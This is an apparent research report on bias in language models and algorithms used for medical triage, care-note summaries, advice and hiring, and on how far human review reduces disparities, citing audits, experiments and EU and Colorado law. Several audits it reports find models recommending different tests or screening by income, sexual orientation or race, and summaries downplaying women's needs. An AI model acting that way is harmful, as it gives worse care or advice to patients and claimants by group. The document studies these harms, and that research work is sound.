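In April 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues published an audit of nine AI models using 1,000 emergency care cases. They gave the models each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, keeping the clinical details the same. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients.

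UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that AI models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or a mental-health assessment for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models recommended mental-health assessments six to seven times as often for the LGBTQIA+ groups as for others, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences.

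The income result is the easiest to judge because a patient's income doesn't change what a scan shows, so there is no medical reason for the difference. But most anti-discrimination statutes do not list income or homelessness, so some of the least defensible differences may be among the hardest to challenge in court.

Mental health is less simple because depression is more common among gay and transgender people, so a doctor could defend asking them a screening question. It is much harder to defend sending someone with a broken wrist for a psychiatric assessment because the notes mention that he is gay. Extra care can also do harm, since an unnecessary invasive procedure carries risks of its own.

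*New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 with 500 cases and found no improvement over GPT-4o. For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case, while GPT-4o had recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

#### Studies that found little or nothing

Pain treatment is a good place to look for bias because human doctors have a poor record there. In one emergency-department study, 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men with similar pain scores. Young and Matthews (2026) cite that study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* They audited 17 models, varying the patient's race and sex, either stated directly or implied by a name.

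None of the 1,386 comparisons in the paper's main test showed a reliable difference. The results for pain severity ratings were precise enough to rule out a gap of even one point on a ten-point scale. The opioid results were less precise, and the first of the paper's two studies could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The same white male reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one configuration and 93% from another.

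Other recent model audits also report small effects of race and sex. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* covers 25,380 recommendations based on dental X-rays. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all changed some answers when researchers added a race or sex label, but the largest shift was less than 6% of the distance between two neighbouring answer categories. Claude gave slightly worse prognoses for Black patients and slightly better ones for Asian patients than for white patients. In the triage part of their study, Vohra and Ravikiran found that patients' names made no reliable difference to whether the models would escalate their cases.

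Older models showed more bias, at least by sex. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reported that 15 of the 16 studies that looked for gender bias found it, although several of those studies tested tasks such as writing recommendation letters. Some gaps may also depend on the model and the language. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, which tested three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women had less need for pain medication. Young and Matthews found no such gap in the versions of Qwen they tested.

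#### Why the medical results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when race and sex are considered separately from other characteristics. Some of the largest effects Omar and colleagues found concerned sexual orientation and income, and the pain study varied neither. Young and Matthews also describe a triage audit that compared the models' priorities with patients' later outcomes. Psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use and age led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. A psychiatric condition can count as a disability and age is protected in many settings, so a hospital that checked only race and sex would miss characteristics that the law covers.

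As in hiring, testing race and sex separately can miss gaps, so *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) checked emergency triage for each combination of race and sex.

Random variation explains some of the high figures. In an earlier study by Young and Matthews, switching the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of triage answers, depending on the model. But in another study that they cite, six models changed their answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of repeats of an identical prompt. A rate of 10% might therefore be mostly noise, while 44% is hard to explain that way. These rates also don't show which sex the changes favour, since half could favour women and half men.

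#### A health product and an older algorithm

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 and soon reported that about 40 million people used it daily. A month later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published an audit of the product, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 medical scenarios and ran each under 16 conditions that varied race, gender, access to care and how seriously other people took the symptoms (Mount Sinai, *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, 2026).

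epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect on ChatGPT's advice. That is reassuring, though a test of 960 conversations could easily miss a difference of a few percentage points. The advice was not urgent enough in 52% of true emergencies, and it became much less urgent when the scenario included someone playing down the symptoms. If relatives dismiss women's pain more often than men's, ChatGPT could give women worse advice in practice even if it passed every test that changes only the patient's sex.

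The best-known evidence on outcomes in medicine comes from a commercial algorithm that helped decide which patients got extra care. It used past spending as a proxy for how ill someone was. Because the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Young and Matthews estimate that it reached millions of patients. The algorithm was not a language model, but a language model trained on records of unequal treatment could produce the same error.

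### Public services

Councils in England arrange care for older people who cannot manage alone, and allocate it according to need. Social workers' notes about one person can span decades, so a tool that summarises them is attractive. The tool looks harmless because it doesn't approve or refuse care.

Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for gender bias using a London council's case notes on 617 people. A model rewrote each note with the person's gender swapped, and software checked that the two versions otherwise matched. Four models then summarised both versions. The study is a model audit, but an unusually realistic one, because social workers wrote the original notes about real clients.

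Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any measure. Google's Gemma mentioned physical health about 5% more often for men and mental health about 8% more often. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" described men. In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man was described as having "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the female version of the same person was described as "independent and able to maintain her personal care".

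The model mostly left information out of the women's summaries and rarely made things up. In about 1.6 million checks for medical terms, Rickman found 18 terms invented by the models. A council that tested its tool only for false statements would therefore find almost no problems.

Suppose a manager has 30 referrals and enough staff for five visits this week. She reads the summaries and picks the five people who sound worst off. The man with the complex history gets a visit on Tuesday, and the "independent" woman waits until next month. The software didn't recommend either choice, and the manager applied the same standard to everyone. When a social worker sees the woman, the visit may correct the impression, but she has already waited. Rickman thinks it would be too optimistic to expect a visit to undo the effect entirely.

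Providers' rules may not cover this. Anthropic's review requirement, for example, exempts most internal summaries. A council could check for the problem by comparing how long men and women with similar assessed needs wait for help, or by giving managers male and female versions of the same summaries and seeing whom they put first.

The finding applies to one small model from 2024, and Rickman used only notes of up to 500 words. Rickman's finding of no gender bias in Llama 3 may be just as narrow, because other researchers found more gender bias when that model summarised Wikipedia text.

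### Advice to users

People also ask chatbots for advice about themselves, such as what salary to request. If a model suggests a lower figure to a woman than to a man with the same experience, she may request that figure and the employer may accept it, without either knowing about the difference. Title VII fits this case poorly because the employer did nothing wrong. EU and UK rules against discrimination in services might cover the chatbot itself.

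Early model audits found differences between demographic groups. Young and Matthews describe one in which advice across 42 types of question was worse for names associated with women and racial minorities, and worst for those associated with Black women. In another, which used 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. Vohra and Ravikiran point to a 2024 study in which the groups that models favoured depended on the question. Models preferred some groups as job candidates but assigned them lower salaries.

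Later studies only partly replicate these findings. Users' names mostly made little difference in the advice that Tonneau and colleagues tested, or in OpenAI's study of real ChatGPT requests.

#### Dialect

The effect of dialect has held up better. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models texts in African American English and standard American English and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death. When asked about Black people directly, newer models gave much more positive answers. Training seemed to have improved what the models said about race without removing their bias against the dialect.

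In 2026, Törnberg and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* reported dialect penalties that support this, although informality may explain part of the penalties.

Dialect may matter even more outside hiring, because people describe symptoms, ask about a flat or explain a missed benefits appointment in their own words. Hiding a person's name leaves their dialect visible. A vendor could use software to extract the relevant facts and score only those, but the vendor would need to check that the extraction works equally well for every dialect.

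### Evidence from real decisions

None of these model audits traces a language model's answer to a real loan, tenancy, treatment or care package, and any harm there could easily go unnoticed. Many lenders hold no data on race. Patients don't know what advice other patients received, and a woman whose case summary played down her needs has no refusal to appeal. Use of the software is also growing faster than the means of checking it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024, mostly from outside suppliers.

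| Sector | Best evidence | Type of evidence | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, conventional software | *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* | Outcome evidence | Minority applicants denied 1–2 points more often after adjusting for observed risk |
| Credit, language models, race stated | Bowen and colleagues | Model audit, 2024 models | Against Black applicants |
| Credit, language models, neighbourhood described | Agarwal and colleagues | Model audit, small open models | Against minority neighbourhoods in three of four models |
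| Credit, language models, names only | Vohra and Ravikiran | Model audit, current models | No reliable difference |
| Housing | *Louis v. SafeRent* | Lawsuit over a conventional score, settled | Alleged harm to Black and Hispanic renters |
| Health care, emergency cases | Omar and colleagues | Model audit | More mental-health screening for LGBTQIA+ patients; less advanced testing for several marginalised groups |
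| Health care, pain | Young and Matthews | Model audit | No reliable difference by race or sex; opioid results less certain |
| Health care, ChatGPT Health | Ramaswamy and colleagues | Product audit | No significant difference by race or gender |
| Public services | Rickman | Model audit on real records | Women's needs played down by Gemma; no difference with Llama 3 |
| Salary and other advice | Tonneau and colleagues | Model audit | Little difference by name; varies with dialect and stated race |
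| Dialect, any sector | Törnberg | Model audit | Against writers of African American English |

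## Does human review prevent discriminatory outcomes?

Human review rarely removes a disparate effect by itself. The large model providers require a person to check important automated decisions, and EU law and Colorado's replacement act rely on similar checks. But in the main experiments on hiring, people who received biased advice shifted towards it. The best evidence that review can help comes from a Danish recruitment agency whose recruiters could look beyond the AI's list of candidates.

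A reviewer has to notice discrimination before correcting it. A reviewer can notice it when the evidence is in one file, such as a note that an applicant is "too old for the team". But a disparate effect is visible only when someone compares results across many files, and a reviewer usually reads one file at a time.

### A gap that no single file shows

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to assess 1,000 claimants from each of two ethnic groups. The model approves 70% of group A and 60% of group B. Caseworkers then review every refusal and reverse a tenth in each group.

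| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved by the model | 700 (70%) | 600 (60%) | 10 points |
| Refused by the model | 300 | 400 | |
| Refusals reversed | 30 | 40 | |
| Approved after review | 730 (73%) | 640 (64%) | 9 points |

The caseworkers have helped 70 people, but they have narrowed the gap by only one point. If they reverse the same fraction $r$ of refusals in both groups, then:

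$$\text{gap after review} = (1 - r) \times \text{gap before review}$$

If reviewers reversed the same share of refusals in each group, they could close the gap only by reversing every refusal. To raise group B's approval rate to 73%, they would have to reverse 130 of its 400 refusals, or 32.5%, and they would have no reason to do that unless they saw far more mistakes in that group's files.

Caseworkers who review a model's refusals one at a time may see nothing wrong with any of them. Perhaps the model refuses claimants who cannot document every address from the past five years, and people in one group move more often than people in another. Each refusal then follows a rule that looks reasonable, but the group that moves more is refused more often. The difference in refusal rates could also be lawful, because the groups may differ in how many people qualify. A caseworker can't tell from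 one file whether the difference is lawful.

### What people do with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested what happens when the model's bias is much larger. They asked 528 people in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was an unqualified decoy. Anyone who avoided the decoy therefore had to pick more people from one group than the other.

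Participants did one round without advice, then three with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations from a simulated AI. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real embedding models had ranked résumés. The table gives the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager.

| AI advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people chose mostly white candidates |
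|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Without AI advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. With moderately biased advice, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the AI's. They resisted severe bias only slightly. The AI influenced even people who rated its recommendations as poor. When it strongly favoured non-white candidates for high-status jobs, these people's chance of choosing mostly white candidates fell by about 45 percentage points.

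Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates seemed to reduce stereotyped choices. The test measures how quickly people link ideas, in this case race and social status. Participants who took it first chose Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13% more often than those who took it afterwards. This was only a trend, since none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. It also appeared in choices across all the rounds, so it doesn't show that the test made people follow biased advice less.

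The experiment probably overstates how closely recruiters would follow an AI's recommendations. The candidates were about equally good, so the recommendation was a convenient tiebreaker. The simulated biases were also far larger than the gaps of a few points that audits find in most recent chat models. The study is good evidence that people pass on an AI's bias, but it doesn't measure how biased real screening tools are.

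Professionals followed AI advice much less closely in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports on 1,411 human-resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

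Despite that warning, they followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Neither AI had much influence. People chose the applicant the AI clearly favoured only about 55% of the time, but this was enough to change who got chosen. Professionals working alone favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men.

The reviewers' own preferences also affected their decisions, and the fair AI did not remove bias based on nationality. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

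Short experiments may miss what happens as people get used to a tool. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2018 study of Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back toward their earlier practice. A tool's influence could therefore fade over time, reducing the harm from a biased tool or the benefit of a fair one.

### Where reviewers narrowed a gap

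For *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies handled by Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, an AI system (not a chatbot) scored how well the text of CVs matched the job advertisement and recommended 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could consult or skip this list, then search the database for other people to contact.

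The researchers divided women's selection rate by men's, which is similar to an impact ratio. If Jobindex had simply contacted the candidates at the top of the AI's list, the ratio would have been 0.70. It was 0.81 when recruiters didn't use the list and 0.85 when they used it and could also do their own searches.

Some of the difference between the last two figures may come from the jobs, because recruiters decided when to use the list, often according to the industry or the difficulty of the vacancy. The fairer comparison is within the 37,070 vacancies where they did use it:

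| Candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Top of the AI's list | 0.71 |
| Contacted from the AI's list | 0.79 |
| Found and contacted through the recruiter's own search | 0.88 |
| Everyone contacted | 0.85 |

Recruiters therefore narrowed the gap on the same vacancies, both when they chose from the list and when they searched beyond it, but they didn't close it. Some of the remaining gap may reflect which jobs employers advertised, because the ratio counts all the men and women in the database, whether or not they suit the vacancy. Jobindex also doesn't know whom employers hired, so this is evidence only about who heard of a job.

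The Danish recruiters had advantages that many reviewers lack. Jobindex hid candidates' names, photos and gender in the search results. Recruiters saw about 106 CVs per vacancy and opened about 24. The ratio was higher among the candidates they opened than among those they merely saw. Most importantly, they could add people the AI had left out. The hospital's recruiter, who opens only the top 40 résumés, can remove someone from the shortlist but never sees the other 560 applicants, some of whom may have been wrongly excluded.

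Human review may not improve when the AI does. Kaya and Bogers describe a 2022 experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found an effect he called "falling asleep at the wheel." Experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI, but did worse than inexperienced ones when both had a higher-quality AI.

A much smaller experiment tested whether reviewers do better when warned about bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts to make parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a visual explanation of the AI's possible ethnic bias. People showed less ethnic and sex bias with the explanation than when deciding alone, but only marginally less than with advice but no explanation. The researchers had balanced the AI's recommendations in advance and generated the bias figures at random, so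 the result doesn't show that a warning helps people correct a biased model. In Gaudeul's experiment, the warning did not stop the model from influencing choices.

### What the law counts as review

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the organisation must generally let them ask for human intervention and contest the decision. European data protection regulators say in their guidance that a token check doesn't count as human review. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

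The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it harder for an organisation to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software suggests. The word "solely" in the article had seemed to allow this. In the case, a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied information about her creditworthiness. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The German court that referred the case said a poor score led to refusal almost every time. *Better Together*, an article on human oversight in the AI Act, cites the ruling as one of two in which the EU court linked human intervention to fairness.

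The same reasoning could apply to a résumé score if the recruiter almost never interviews low-scoring applicants. How often reviewers override recommendations would then be useful evidence, although a low override rate could also mean that the recommendations were good.

The EU's AI Act requires vendors to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override them, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that this oversight must protect fundamental rights as well as catch inaccurate results. But people disagree about what a fair result is, which makes it hard to prove that the AI unduly swayed a reviewer. The paper concludes that expert testimony may be the only workable proof for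 now.

Colorado offers review only after the decision, so the review works more like an appeal. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives the most detailed definition of human review of the three. The reviewer must have training and authority, consider the available primary evidence, and know the main factors behind the output. The reviewer also may not "default to the system output", which is close to the problem in Wilson's experiment. But a regulator looking at one file can't easily tell whether the reviewer agreed with the AI or deferred to it.

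| Law | When a person must be involved | What makes the review meaningful | Must the reviewer compare groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions that would otherwise be fully automated, with exceptions | Authority, competence and attention to all relevant data | No |
| EU AI Act | While a high-risk system is in use; for hiring, credit and benefits, from December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and awareness of automation bias | Not expressly |
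| Colorado, from January 2027 | On request after an unfavourable outcome, if "commercially reasonable" | Training, authority, primary evidence and no deferring to the output | No |

Adding a human reviewer does not necessarily exempt a company from Colorado's act. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's view that the act can apply even when a person makes the final decision, if the software's output materially influenced it. The act's right to correct data excludes opinions, predictions and scores, so a rejected applicant could correct a wrong graduation date but not demand a higher score. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* objects that the act exempts many industries likely to use these tools. Draft rules from August 2026 would strengthen the reviewer's independence, according to the law firm Ogletree.

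### Favourable decisions without review

Colorado's right to review applies only to unfavourable outcomes. Anthropic similarly lets customers grant a public benefit without human review if the decision is wholly favourable and the law permits it. In the benefits example, the agency could approve 1,300 of the 2,000 claims this way, leaving caseworkers with 65% fewer files to review. But caseworkers who see only refusals can't tell whether the model has approved weaker claims from one group than from others.

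Suppose 60% of the people in each group qualify, and the model's 10-point gap arises because it approves 100 claimants in group A who lack a required document. Every refusal is then correct under the agency's rules, so a careful caseworker reverses none. But claimants in group B who lack the same document are refused, and the evidence of this unequal treatment is in the approved files, which nobody reads.

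The agency could find this by checking a random sample of approvals. If it checked 100 approvals from each group, it would expect to find about 14 mistakes in group A and none in group B. Mixing these files with refusals and hiding the model's decision would stop caseworkers from simply agreeing with it.

### What reviewers are good for, and which designs have support

There are still reasons to keep the reviewer. Wilson and colleagues defend keeping people involved because they are flexible, accountable and capable of moral judgement. A caseworker can notice that the model misread a payslip, or that a claimant missed an appointment because she was in hospital. On appeal, the claimant can add facts that the model never had, and an official can give reasons that a tribunal can test. In the benefits example, review helped the 70 people whose refusals the caseworkers reversed, even though the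 gap between the groups barely changed.

One proposed improvement is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and other designs in a 2021 experiment on choosing healthier meals. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice, but the study didn't measure discrimination. The Danish results don't clearly support deciding first, since the recruiters with the most equal results saw the AI's list before they searched. Recording a first decision would at least let an employer measure how often the advice changed it.

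Another proposal is to show reviewers the totals for each group. In EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and potential biases. Gaudeul and colleagues also suggest monitoring outcomes and checking the decisions in which people overrode the AI. These recommendations are based on the study's findings, but the experiment did not test them. The arithmetic in the benefits example supports them, because the gap is visible only in the totals.

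It is safer to give the totals to a manager who can change the system than to a caseworker. A caseworker who learns that group B has a lower approval rate might start approving weaker claims from that group, which would be disparate treatment. A manager might find that the five-year address rule causes most of the gap, ask whether the agency needs it, and shorten it to one year for everyone.
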